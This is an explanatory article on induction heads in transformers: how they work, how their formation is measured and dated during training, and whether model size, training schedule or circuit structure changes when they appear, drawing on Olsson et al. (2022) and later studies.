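# When induction heads form in training, and whether model size changes the timing

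## Induction heads, training loss and how time is counted in training

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It continues patterns that appeared earlier in a text. If the text has already contained "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), working at the AI company Anthropic, found and named these heads in very small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the heads form abruptly and early in training, after roughly the same amount of text in models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

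### Prediction, loss and the inside of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Spreading probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the size Olsson and colleagues used, gives a loss of 11.1 nats, which is about where an untrained model starts. For each batch of text, training computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then makes an update, which moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

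Each token position in the model has its own vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. The length of the vector is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Each layer contains several attention heads side by side, which are the only parts that move information between positions. They are usually followed by a block that works on each position separately.

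An attention head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from every position up to and including that one, then takes the dot product of the query with each key. It converts the results into shares that add up to one, which are the head's attention. The head then averages another set of vectors, the "values", weighted by these shares, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current position's residual stream. Separate sets of learned weights determine where a head attends and what it adds to the residual stream, and an induction head needs both sets to be right.

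### The two-head circuit

This example uses the opening of the first Harry Potter book, as both Anthropic papers do. The text so far is "Mrs Dursley was thin and blonde … Mrs". For simplicity, "Dursley" counts as one token here, though real models split it into several.

The process starts in an earlier layer, where a previous-token head attends from "Dursley" to the token before it, "Mrs", and adds information about "Mrs" to the residual stream at "Dursley". The vector at "Dursley" then encodes both the current token and the one before it.

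In a later layer, at the second "Mrs", the induction head forms its query from the current token. Its keys come from the previous-token head's output, so the query for "Mrs" matches the position whose *predecessor* was "Mrs", which is "Dursley". The head attends there, copies the token's identity, and raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call shifting the keys by one token the central trick. If there is no earlier match, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

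None of this depends on which tokens are involved. The same head will continue a repeated string of random tokens that no training text contained. This copying can also cause mistakes. Olsson and colleagues found that once a model's induction heads had formed, it was worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This account is nearly exact for the first half of the circuit and a good approximation for the second. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the 2022 paper, tested it in two-layer models by replacing real attention patterns with idealised ones. For the earlier head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing that head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added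 another 10%. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different route to the same behaviour, in which an earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and passes on its *position*, which the induction head then moves forward by one.

### Why one ordinary attention layer cannot do it

With a single layer, the attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and how far apart they are. When the second "Mrs" is the current token, the score for "Dursley" cannot reflect what came just before "Dursley", because no earlier layer has copied that information to its position. The head could attend to the first "Mrs" instead, but that position holds information only about "Mrs", not about the word that follows it.

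One-layer models have a crude substitute for induction heads. They use statistics learned in training to attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, and they copy those tokens. This helps with familiar phrases but fails on random strings.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Suppose Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds a number i, and Bob must work out the i-th bit from a single message from Alice. The message must have at least k bits to guarantee that he can. This problem can be written as an induction task, using a sequence that alternates Bob's symbols with Alice's bits and has a question mark just before bit i and another at the end. The correct induction answer at the end is then bit i. A single attention layer's output at that point is a ratio of sums over positions,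 so Alice can reduce her half of the sequence to a few numbers per head and send those. The message's length is proportional to heads × vector dimension × bits of precision, so for one layer to solve the task, that product must grow at least in proportion to the input length. Two layers can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension, and precision that grows only logarithmically with the input length.

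Olsson and colleagues built a variant in which each key is a learned blend of the current token's key and the previous token's. This makes the one-token shift part of the architecture, and one-layer models with this change do develop the ability, unlike ordinary ones.

### Two scores, and what each can miss

Researchers date the formation of induction heads with two measurements. One looks at the model's predictions and the other at its attention.

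The **in-context learning score** is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. Olsson and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their scores are negative. The positive form, used by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, is easier to read because a higher score means that the extra context helps more. In this form, Olsson and colleagues found a score of about 0.4 nats once induction heads had formed, which means that the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, taking the geometric average.

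"In-context learning" usually means picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, but Yin and Steinhardt found that the in-context learning score tracks this ability poorly. They disabled different groups of heads in 12 models. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads, as long as they kept the "function vector" heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function vector heads did in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank as models got larger.

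*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports a training experiment that points to the same conclusion. The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models, one normally and one with some positions left out of the loss. The omitted positions, 31.7% of the training data, were those where copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair of tokens would give the right answer. The second model's in-context learning score never jumped and gradually worsened. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that require generating an answer rather than copying it, this model averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal one. When the researchers also kept the correct answer out of the examples, the second model led by 22.1% to 15.1%. When they computed the normal model's score only at positions that copying cannot predict, the jump disappeared. The jump therefore mostly reflects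 copying, which makes the score useful for dating induction heads but a poor guide to when broader in-context learning develops.

Olsson and colleagues also warn that a constant score may reflect different mechanisms at different times. The score is the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and a model's prediction of the 50th token keeps improving throughout training.

The **prefix-matching score** looks at a head directly. The experimenter feeds in a string of s random tokens followed by the same string again, and measures how much attention the head gives to the token that an ideal induction head would pick. If A(j → k) is the attention from position j to position k, the score is

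(1/(s−1)) × Σ A(s+i → i+1), summed over i from 1 to s−1.

The tokens are random, so ordinary word statistics can't help. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times, while many later researchers use 50 tokens repeated twice. In Şahin and colleagues' billion-parameter model, the best head scored 0.076 before any training. It reached 0.122 when they pasted in the output of a trained layer containing a previous-token head. In normal training, 12 of the model's 128 heads went above 0.8.

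An induction head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues noticed a few heads in their larger models that match prefixes but then *lower* that probability. In the copying-deprived model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did this, compared with two of ten in the normal model. The test can also overlook relevant heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found "concept" induction heads in four models of about seven or eight billion parameters. These heads copy whole words and attend to a word's *last* token, so for "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", they attend to "ane". The random tokens used in the test contain no whole words for them to copy.

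Researchers usually date the formation of induction heads by the emergence point, where the prefix-matching score begins to rise steeply. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fit connected straight lines to the best head's score curve and take the first point where two lines meet. In their example run, the model's accuracy at completing repeated strings rises slightly later than the score. This makes sense because accuracy improves only once the model ranks the right token above all others. Two papers that use different measures can therefore report slightly different dates for the same change in a model.

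### The loss bump

The formation of induction heads is also visible in the ordinary training curve. Loss normally falls fast at first and then ever more slowly, but for a short stretch early in training it falls visibly more steeply than just before or just after. Olsson and colleagues call this stretch the bump, although the loss does not go up. Most new abilities are too narrow to show in an average over so many tokens, but copying shows because repetition is so common in text, as the 31.7% figure suggests. One-layer models have no bump. The term "phase change" covers the formation of the heads, the jump in the in-context learning score and the bump in the loss.

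### Three clocks

To say *when* this happens, one has to choose a unit of time. The obvious choice is to count updates, U. Most papers on language models instead count training tokens, N. If each update uses a batch of B sequences and each sequence is C tokens long, then

N = U × B × C.

For example, 1,000 updates on batches of 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens come to 1,000 × 128 × 8,192, or about 1.05 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues also used sequences of 8,192 tokens for their main series of models, and they give 2,048 updates as 2.15 billion tokens, which is also about 1.05 million tokens per update.

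Theorists tend to use a third measure of time. Each plain update moves the parameters down the slope of the loss, by the slope times a small number called the learning rate. If the learning rate shrinks and the number of updates grows to match, the path of training approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, whose time is roughly learning rate × updates. Gradient flow has no batches or noise, so B drops out, and C matters only because longer sequences change what there is to learn. This measure applies only loosely to real training, because developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, and raise the learning rate gradually at the start. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, this warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens. If the rate rose linearly from zero, gradient-flow time ran at half its normal speed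 on average over that stretch.

The clocks can disagree badly, as three invented runs with a constant learning rate of 0.001 illustrate:

| Run | Updates (U) | Batch size × context length | Tokens (N) | Gradient-flow time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large batches | 1,000 | 128 × 8,192 | 1.05 billion | 1 |
| Small batches, same updates | 1,000 | 16 × 1,024 | 16 million | 1 |
| Small batches, same tokens | 64,000 | 16 × 1,024 | 1.05 billion | 64 |

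If induction heads formed after a fixed number of updates, the first two runs would develop them together, whereas if they formed after a fixed number of tokens, the first and third runs would. These possibilities can't be distinguished when every model has the same batch size and context length, because each measure of training time is then a fixed multiple of the others. The choice of measure matters in practice. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size, the runs with small batches formed induction heads later when measured in updates but earlier when measured in tokens.

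Changing the size of the model does not change N = U × B × C, so the choice of how to count training time cannot by itself explain away the 2022 finding. Gradient descent changes every parameter slightly at each update, and mathematical work on simplified transformers treats the sudden rise as the end of a long, slow build-up. A bigger model has longer vectors, more layers and many more heads that could pair up, and any of these might speed up or slow down that build-up. Gradual training alone does not explain why a model a thousand times larger would form these circuits after the same number of tokens.

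## The 2022 finding and the case that all model sizes share one window

The evidence for a common window comes from 34 transformers, with one training run for each. Olsson and colleagues sorted them into four series. They trained two series of small models for the study, with one to six layers. The models in one series had only attention layers, while those in the other also had MLPs, the blocks that work on each position separately. The third series, the "full-scale" models, consisted of six transformers with 13 million to 13 billion parameters that Anthropic was already using in other projects. The fourth tested a modified form of attention, the "smeared key", alongside ordinary models of the same shape. The researchers also trained the small models again on a dataset of internet books to see whether the choice of text made a difference.

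### Four changes in one window

Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of each model during training and ran every snapshot on the same 10,000 texts. In models with at least two layers, the in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By about 5 billion it reached roughly 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. They estimate that more than three-quarters of the final score appears in this window. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) report in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that every model in the full-scale series was trained on 400 billion tokens, so the change is over after little more than 1% of training.

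The jump does not depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens for the comparison. Before the window, a model's loss falls over the first 50 or so tokens of a text and then nearly levels off, so further context hardly helps. After the window, the loss keeps falling well beyond the first 50 or so.

Induction heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score, form during the same stretch of training, and the loss bump occurs then too. Olsson and colleagues point out that the bump is the only place where the loss curve is not convex. In the small models, it is also where the loss first separates from that of a one-layer model.

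The fourth change is a turn in the model's predictions as a whole. The researchers took one token from each of the 10,000 texts and recorded the model's loss on each token. Each snapshot is then a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, and a training run is a path through that space. They plotted these paths in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points differ most. Every path bends sharply during the window except those of the one-layer models, which also form no induction heads, have no loss bump and gain little in-context learning.

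The researchers found that most of the change in the model's predictions was in repeated text. In the Harry Potter passage, for example, the model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys" when the phrase had already appeared. This is what we would expect if induction heads caused the jump.

Model size affects where induction heads form. In the small attention-only models, they appear in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they are more often in the second-to-last layer, and in the 24- and 40-layer models, most of them are in the first half of the network. Yet Olsson and colleagues saw the same abrupt change early in training in a two-layer model with 24 attention heads and in the 40-layer model, which has 1,600.

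### A jump of the same height at every size

The size of the jump is also surprising, because a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model both finish with a score of about 0.4 nats. One might have expected larger models to make better use of context, and longer training to improve the score further.

Olsson and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the pair of positions they had picked. They measured the improvement from various earlier tokens to the last token of the context, the 8,192nd, and again found only small differences between models. For some starting points, the small models improved slightly more than the large ones.

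Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, perhaps because they have stored more information about the world and so need less context to identify the kind of text. After that, large and small models improve by about the same number of nats. That improvement is probably harder for a large model, which starts from a lower loss and has already made the easy gains. It is unclear why the greater ability and the greater difficulty should roughly cancel out, and Olsson and colleagues left the question open.

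The score can differ between models of similar size that learn from identical text. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models in the three-billion-parameter class, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second started shallow, and the researchers deepened it during training by duplicating blocks of layers. The third ran a block of eight layers twice in each pass, which gave it the same effective depth with fewer parameters. The predictions of the second and third models improved more between early and late tokens than those of the ordinary transformer.

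The deepened and looped models scored higher because they started further behind the ordinary model, not because they were better at predicting the 500th token. The deepened model caught up only at around the 1,000th token, and the looped model never did. The constant 0.4 nats is therefore best read as a pattern among conventional transformers that Anthropic trained similarly. It is weak evidence that large and small models use context in the same way.

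### Moving the change on purpose

Four changes are unlikely to coincide in dozens of models by chance, but their coincidence doesn't establish which one causes the others. Olsson and colleagues therefore looked for more direct evidence.

The researchers first removed heads one at a time from the small models, at every snapshot, while holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing an induction head also moved the model's predictions back towards what they had been before the change. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because attention heads and MLPs can interact. The researchers did not repeat the test on the full-scale models, which would have taken much more compute.

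*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that removing a head from a finished model can show that the model needs the head at that point in training, but not that in-context learning developed because the head formed. To test that, one would want to change when induction heads form and see whether the timing of in-context learning changes too.

The smeared-key experiment does this. It uses the variant mentioned earlier, in which Olsson and colleagues blended each position's key with the one before it:

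k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the original key, k′ⱼ is the new one, and α is an extra number that the model learns for each head. The function σ converts α into a weight between 0 and 1. The head works as usual when the weight is 1, and each position has its predecessor's key when the weight is 0. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

In the "Mrs Dursley … Mrs" example, a weight near 0 gives the position of "Dursley" the key that belongs to "Mrs". When the second "Mrs" appears, its query matches that key, and the head attends to "Dursley". The formula does not change the values, so the head still copies "Dursley". A single head can therefore perform induction without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

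If induction heads are the main source of the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it sooner than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, part of the jump might come early and the rest at the normal time. The results fit the first prediction. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, unlike the ordinary one-layer model, and the two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

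This is good evidence for small models, but it doesn't extend far beyond them. Olsson and colleagues write at one point that the change came earlier in "two-layer and larger models", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats this for deeper models in general. But the only smeared-key models listed in their description of the experiment have one or two layers. They rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

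A later design supports the basic result. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) let each head blend neighbouring values as well as neighbouring keys. On sequences of random tokens in which every repeated token has the same successor as before, a one-layer model with this change learned to copy perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. Giving the ordinary model four layers did not speed it up. One likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues set the blending weights at random before training, so with many heads, a few will start close to the combination that induction requires.

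In the smeared-key experiment, both two-layer models learned from the same text in the same order, with the same training schedule, but they changed at different times. So neither the text nor the schedule alone determines when the change happens. Part of the delay in ordinary models seems to come from having to build a circuit across two layers.

For larger models, the argument rests mostly on continuity. Every model with more than one layer has a phase change, with about the same score before and after, and the paths on the map of predictions look alike. Olsson and colleagues ask why none of these measurements show a difference if large models work differently. That is a reasonable question, but a difference in timing between large and small models could go unseen because of how the researchers saved the full-scale models.

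### How finely the snapshots can date the change

The small and full-scale series have almost opposite strengths:

| | Small models | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 to 6 | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 |
| Width | 768 in every model | 128 × number of layers, so 512 to 5,120 |
| Largest model | about 42 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| Snapshots per model | 200 | 14 or 15 |
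| Spacing | every 50 updates, or about 52 million tokens | mostly at double the previous number of updates |

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change between 1 and 3 billion tokens, and the small models have close to 40 snapshots in that range, enough to follow the change in detail. However, these models all have the same width, and those that can form induction heads have only two to six layers, so comparing them can't show what happens when a model becomes a thousand times larger.

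The full-scale series has that range, but its snapshots are far apart. The relevant ones come after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 updates, or 1.07, 2.15 and 4.29 billion tokens at the usual rate of about 1.05 million tokens per update. Only the last lies between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

If one model changed at 2.3 billion tokens and another at 4.1 billion, both would look unchanged in the snapshot at 2.15 billion and fully changed in the one at 4.29 billion, even though the second took almost twice as long. If a snapshot caught a model halfway through the change, its intermediate score would help narrow down the date. But Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that having so few points makes it harder to judge the shape of the curves.

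The gap is wider for the two largest models. Anthropic increased their number of tokens per update after 2.15 billion tokens, so their snapshot at 4,096 updates came later than 4.29 billion tokens. If Anthropic had doubled the number immediately, which is again only an illustration, that snapshot would have come at 6.4 billion tokens, and a threefold difference in timing could fit between it and the one before it.

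Even measurements this coarse can rule out a strong effect of size. The largest full-scale model is ten times as wide and ten times as deep as the smallest. If the date were proportional to width, a change at 2.5 billion tokens in the smallest model would become a change at 25 billion in the largest. More than three doublings separate those figures, and nobody could miss that. A weaker relationship would be much easier to overlook. If the date grew with the square root of width, it would shift by a factor of 3.2 across the whole series, and by a factor of 2 across the four models that kept the same number of tokens per update. That is about the limit of what the snapshots can resolve. (These figures are also illustrations and do not come from the 2022 paper.)

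The full-scale models are also hard to compare because Anthropic set the width at 128 times the number of layers, so no two of them differ in width alone or depth alone. If extra width delayed induction heads and extra depth made them form earlier, or the reverse, the two effects could cancel, and size would appear to make no difference.

The paper's two ranges for the phase change also agree less well than a single window would suggest. The main argument gives roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while the technical details give about 1 to 3 billion for the small models, so the ranges overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion. Later work differs on which range it cites. Aoyama and colleagues give the 2022 result as 1 to 3 billion, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives 2.5 to 5 billion.

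Comparing the two series does not establish that larger models change later, because the series differ in more than size. The full-scale models were trained on an improved version of the dataset, and some of their heads could attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The six-layer small model with MLPs and the 42-million-parameter full-scale model would make a useful check, because both have six layers, a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer. Any difference in when they change would have to come from something other than width or depth.

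### What the training runs had in common

A shared date is less surprising if the models share almost everything else. Apart from the runs on internet books, the models had these conditions in common:

- **Text.** Within each dataset, every model learned from the same examples in the same order, and no example came up twice. The full-scale models used a newer version of roughly the same mixture.
- **Context length.** All training sequences were 8,192 tokens long.
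- **Tokens per update.** Each update used about a million tokens, though this number rose for the two largest models after 2.15 billion tokens.
- **Learning-rate warm-up.** In the small models, the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens.

The order of the text seems unlikely to explain the shared window. The two-layer model with smeared keys saw the same sequence of text but changed earlier, which would be surprising if one especially repetitive batch had prompted every model to form induction heads. The small models also went through a similar phase change when trained only on books.

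Context length and tokens per update are harder to dismiss. They were the same in nearly all of the runs during the period that matters, so the 2022 results can't show whether the timing depends on tokens or updates, or whether it would be the same under other settings. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) places the phase change at about 64 million tokens in small GPT-2-style models trained for the paper, and at about 2 billion in the publicly available Pythia models. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore does not apply to all transformers. The claim worth testing is that models of different sizes go through the phase change at the same point in training when the other training conditions are the same.

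The warm-up raises a different concern, because the learning rate affects how fast everything in the model develops. Olsson and colleagues answered that the phase change does not line up with any scheduled change in the learning rate or in weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero. For comparison, when they reduced the weight decay in the small models at about 5 billion tokens, a slight kink appeared in all of the loss curves at exactly that point. The phase change comes earlier, so the reduction can't have caused it.

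This is a convincing argument that no single event in the schedule triggers the change, but a less convincing one that the schedule has no influence on when it happens. The small models' range of 1 to 3 billion tokens begins before the warm-up ends, and a shared warm-up can make different models look more alike than they are. For example, two models might form induction heads after 0.5 and 1 billion tokens at the full learning rate. If progress is proportional to the rate, a linear warm-up from zero over the first 1.5 billion tokens would delay this to about 1.2 and 1.75 billion. The slower model would still need twice as much learning as the other, but it would form induction heads after only about 1.4 times as many tokens.

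Having only one run per model is probably a smaller problem. The random start could change when a model forms induction heads and hide an effect of size. But when Aoyama and colleagues trained a small model three times in each of six configurations, the timing varied little between random starts. They did not repeat this with models anywhere near 13 billion parameters.

Olsson and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about what happens in the window. The underlying change may be that the model learns to *compose* layers, so that heads in later layers use what earlier heads have written into the residual stream. Induction heads need this ability, but many other mechanisms might need it too, and all of them could then appear at about the same time.

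In the smeared-key experiment, a one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to draw on, yet it still shows the jump in in-context learning once a single head can do induction alone. Induction is therefore enough to produce a large rise in the in-context learning score, and Olsson and colleagues call it the "minimal mechanism" for such a rise. But in a large model with over a thousand heads, many other combinations of heads could form in the same window, and above some size they might together contribute more to the jump than induction heads do. If so, the prefix-matching score would still correctly date the formation of induction heads, but the loss bump and the in-context learning score would reflect a broader change, which need not depend on model size in the same way.

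## The case from solvable models: a long plateau, then a fast rise

An induction head barely lowers the loss until several parts of the model work together. This dependence alone can produce a long plateau followed by a fast rise, even when every update is small and no batch of text is special. A model with two adjustable parameters is enough to show the effect.

### Two weights that must multiply to one

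Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output is their product. The correct output is 1, so a simple squared loss is

(1 − ab)² / 2.

Both weights start at the same small value e, which here is only a name for the starting size and not the constant 2.718. Under gradient flow, each weight moves down the slope of the loss:

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

The weights a and b each change at a rate proportional to the other. At the start both are small, so both change slowly, even though the error is at its largest. Any growth in one weight then speeds up the other.

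Write u for the product ab. The weights start equal and therefore stay equal, which gives

du/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − u) = 2u(1 − u).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes an infection spreading through a population of fixed size. While u is small it grows exponentially, and it levels off as it approaches 1. Starting from u = e², the time to reach a given value of u is

t = ½ ln [ u(1 − e²) / (e²(1 − u)) ].

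Setting u = ½ gives a wait of almost exactly ln(1/e), which is 2.3 for e = 0.1 and 4.6 for e = 0.01. The rise from 10% to 90% takes ½ ln 81, or 2.2, in both cases because e cancels out, so a smaller start lengthens only the wait. With a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of t corresponds to about 1,000 updates, so the two waits would be about 2,300 and 4,600 updates.

The loss curve barely shows this progress. If both weights start at e = 0.01, they have grown tenfold to 0.1 by the middle of the wait, but their product is only 0.01 and the loss has fallen by just 2%.

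Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved a more general version of this problem long before anyone had described induction heads. They studied networks whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. From suitable starting weights, such a network splits into independent pairs like a and b, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. If a pattern has strength s, its pair obeys

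du/dt = 2u(s − u),

and the time needed to learn it is roughly proportional to 1/s. For e = 0.01, the wait to reach half of the final value is 4.6 when s = 1, 8.5 when s = 0.5 and 34.5 when s = 0.1. The rise stretches too, from 2.2 to 4.4 and 22. The formula also gave a reasonable approximation to simulated networks that started from small random weights, including one nonlinear network, though Saxe and colleagues warned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

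In language, the signal for induction is weak mainly because copying helps on only some tokens. If it helps on a share p of them, we can model this by multiplying the loss above by p. Training then runs at p times its former speed, so the plateau and the rise each take exactly 1/p times as long.

### What a third weight changes

With three weights the loss is (1 − abc)² / 2, and the speed of a becomes bc(1 − abc). If all three weights start at e, each obeys

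da/dt = a²(1 − a³).

Early on, the last factor is close to 1, so the equation is nearly da/dt = a². Its solution is 1/a = 1/e − t, which makes the wait about 1/e instead of ln(1/e). With two weights, each weight doubles at regular intervals throughout the plateau, whereas with three, the doubling time is long at first and shrinks as the weights grow.

The table below shows what happens when some of the three weights are fixed at their final value of 1 from the start. These figures, like the other numerical examples using a, b and c, are illustrations and do not come from any paper.

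| Weights that still have to grow | Wait to one half, e = 0.1 | Wait to one half, e = 0.01 | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Two | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Three | 9.1 | 99 | 2.0 |

A single weight has no plateau, because its speed doesn't depend on any other small quantity. It approaches its final value at a decreasing rate. When more weights have to grow together, the plateau is much longer, but the length of the rise barely changes. With four weights, all starting at 0.01, the plateau would last about 5,000 units of time.

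### From three weights to an induction head

The three weights correspond roughly to the previous-token head, the induction head's matching of queries to keys, and its copying of the token it attends to.

Without copying, attending to the right token doesn't affect the prediction, so there is no gradient to improve matching. Without matching, the previous-token head's output doesn't affect where the later head attends, so the previous-token head gets no gradient from induction either. Without the previous-token head, stronger matching can't find the right position, because no position records what came before it. When all three are present but weak, each gets only a weak gradient.

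The smeared-key experiment of Olsson and colleagues fits this account. Smeared keys make a separate previous-token head unnecessary, so the model has one fewer part to learn and the change should come earlier, as it did in the two-layer model. The one-layer model still changed abruptly, which also fits, because matching and copying still had to develop together.

In a language model, however, the parts may not all start equally small. Even one-layer models learn a crude form of copying, so copying is useful before any induction head exists. If copying is already well developed when the other parts begin to grow, the two-weight formula is a better guide than the three-weight one. This matters for model size because changing the starting size of the weights affects the two formulas very differently.

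The optimiser also complicates this. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Without noise, this would remove the slow start. If both weights moved at a speed of 1, their product would reach one half after 0.6 units of time from e = 0.1 and after 0.7 from e = 0.01, so the starting size would hardly matter. In real training, the gradient for one small circuit is mixed with a lot of noise from the rest of the batch. Adam then mostly divides by the size of the noise, so a stronger signal again produces faster growth. The plateau can therefore still occur under Adam, but its length may not follow the formulas for plain gradient flow.

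### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the idea of interacting parts directly. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on sequences of two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the two. The researchers assigned the labels at random in each sequence, so memorising them didn't help, and the model had to find the matching image and copy its label.

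The loss first fell to a plateau at ln 2, where the model split its probability between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. The loss then dropped abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

The researchers repeated the training while "clamping" parts of the circuit. They forced selected activations to behave as they would in a finished circuit, starting from the first update, and let the model learn the rest. They left only one second-layer head active to keep the results simple.

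| Part supplied from the start | How the rest developed |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 updates |
| Where the previous-token head attends | Much the same |
| The previous-token head's attention and output | A sharper change, lasting about 75,000 updates |
| Copying | A small plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 updates |
| The previous-token head and copying | Close to a smooth exponential fall in the loss |
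| The previous-token head and matching | A smooth exponential fall in the loss |

The plateau disappeared when only one part was left to learn, as in the three-weight model. Singh and colleagues used a version of that model, with vectors in place of single numbers, to guide their experiment. They concluded that the previous-token head, matching and copying are the three main parts whose interaction produces the phase change. Earlier explanations had focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

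The experiment differs from the simple model in how long the rise takes. Supplying one of the model's three equal weights shortens the wait, but the rise still takes about 2 units of time. In the experiment, supplying the previous-token head cut the length of the change by more than half. The parts of a real circuit probably grow at different speeds, which the equal-weight calculation ignores.

The induction heads formed later when the data had more classes of character or more labels. Clamping also showed that extra classes slowed only matching, while extra labels slowed only copying. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models in the same way as extra labels, by making copying harder to learn.

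The same study gives some reason to expect that the number of heads affects timing. The full model had eight heads in its second layer. When the researchers left only one of them active throughout training, the model still solved the task, whichever head they chose, but later than the full model. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first and strongest induction head in the full model. The heads' different starting points may partly explain the order in which they formed, but the heads also seem to affect one another, since the one that came second in the full model was one of the slowest when trained alone. Each induction head could use several previous-token heads, and each previous-token head could serve several induction heads, so a model doesn't have to build every pair separately.

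### Simpler strategies can help or get in the way

The equations for a, b and c describe a model that has only an induction head to learn. Real models also have easier ways to lower the loss, and two studies reached opposite conclusions about how these affect induction heads.

In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2023) used sequences of eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and then a target item whose label the network had to predict. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier that turned their output into a label. Its accuracy on new items first rose slowly as it learned to choose at random among the labels in the sequence, which is right one time in eight instead of one in 32. Accuracy then jumped as an induction head formed.

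To test whether the slow phase mattered, Reddy removed the benefit of guessing by making every possible label appear once in each sequence. Only two of six training runs found the induction solution, and the other four slowly settled into a worse one. In a separate test, Reddy replaced both attention layers with a two-parameter model, using one parameter for attention to the previous token and one for matching. Together with the classifier, this model reproduced the abrupt change and the effects of different kinds of data on the full network, so the jump doesn't depend on the details of a full attention layer.

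Reddy explains the result with a simplified loss in which previous-token attention, matching and the classifier sit inside one another. If there are M possible labels and m of them appear in each sequence, the initial slope for the classifier's parameter is

(M − m) / (M(2m + 1)).

With M = 32 and m = 8 this is about 0.044, so learning to guess among the labels in the sequence starts to train the classifier, and a better classifier gives the attention layers a gradient to follow. With M = m it is zero, so guessing brings no benefit, and training starts at a flat point and can leave it in the wrong direction. Reddy found this by simulating a loss function built to resemble the network's, so the explanation fits the experiments but is not proven for transformers. Language models often use the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, and Reddy notes that this might make the slow phase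 unnecessary.

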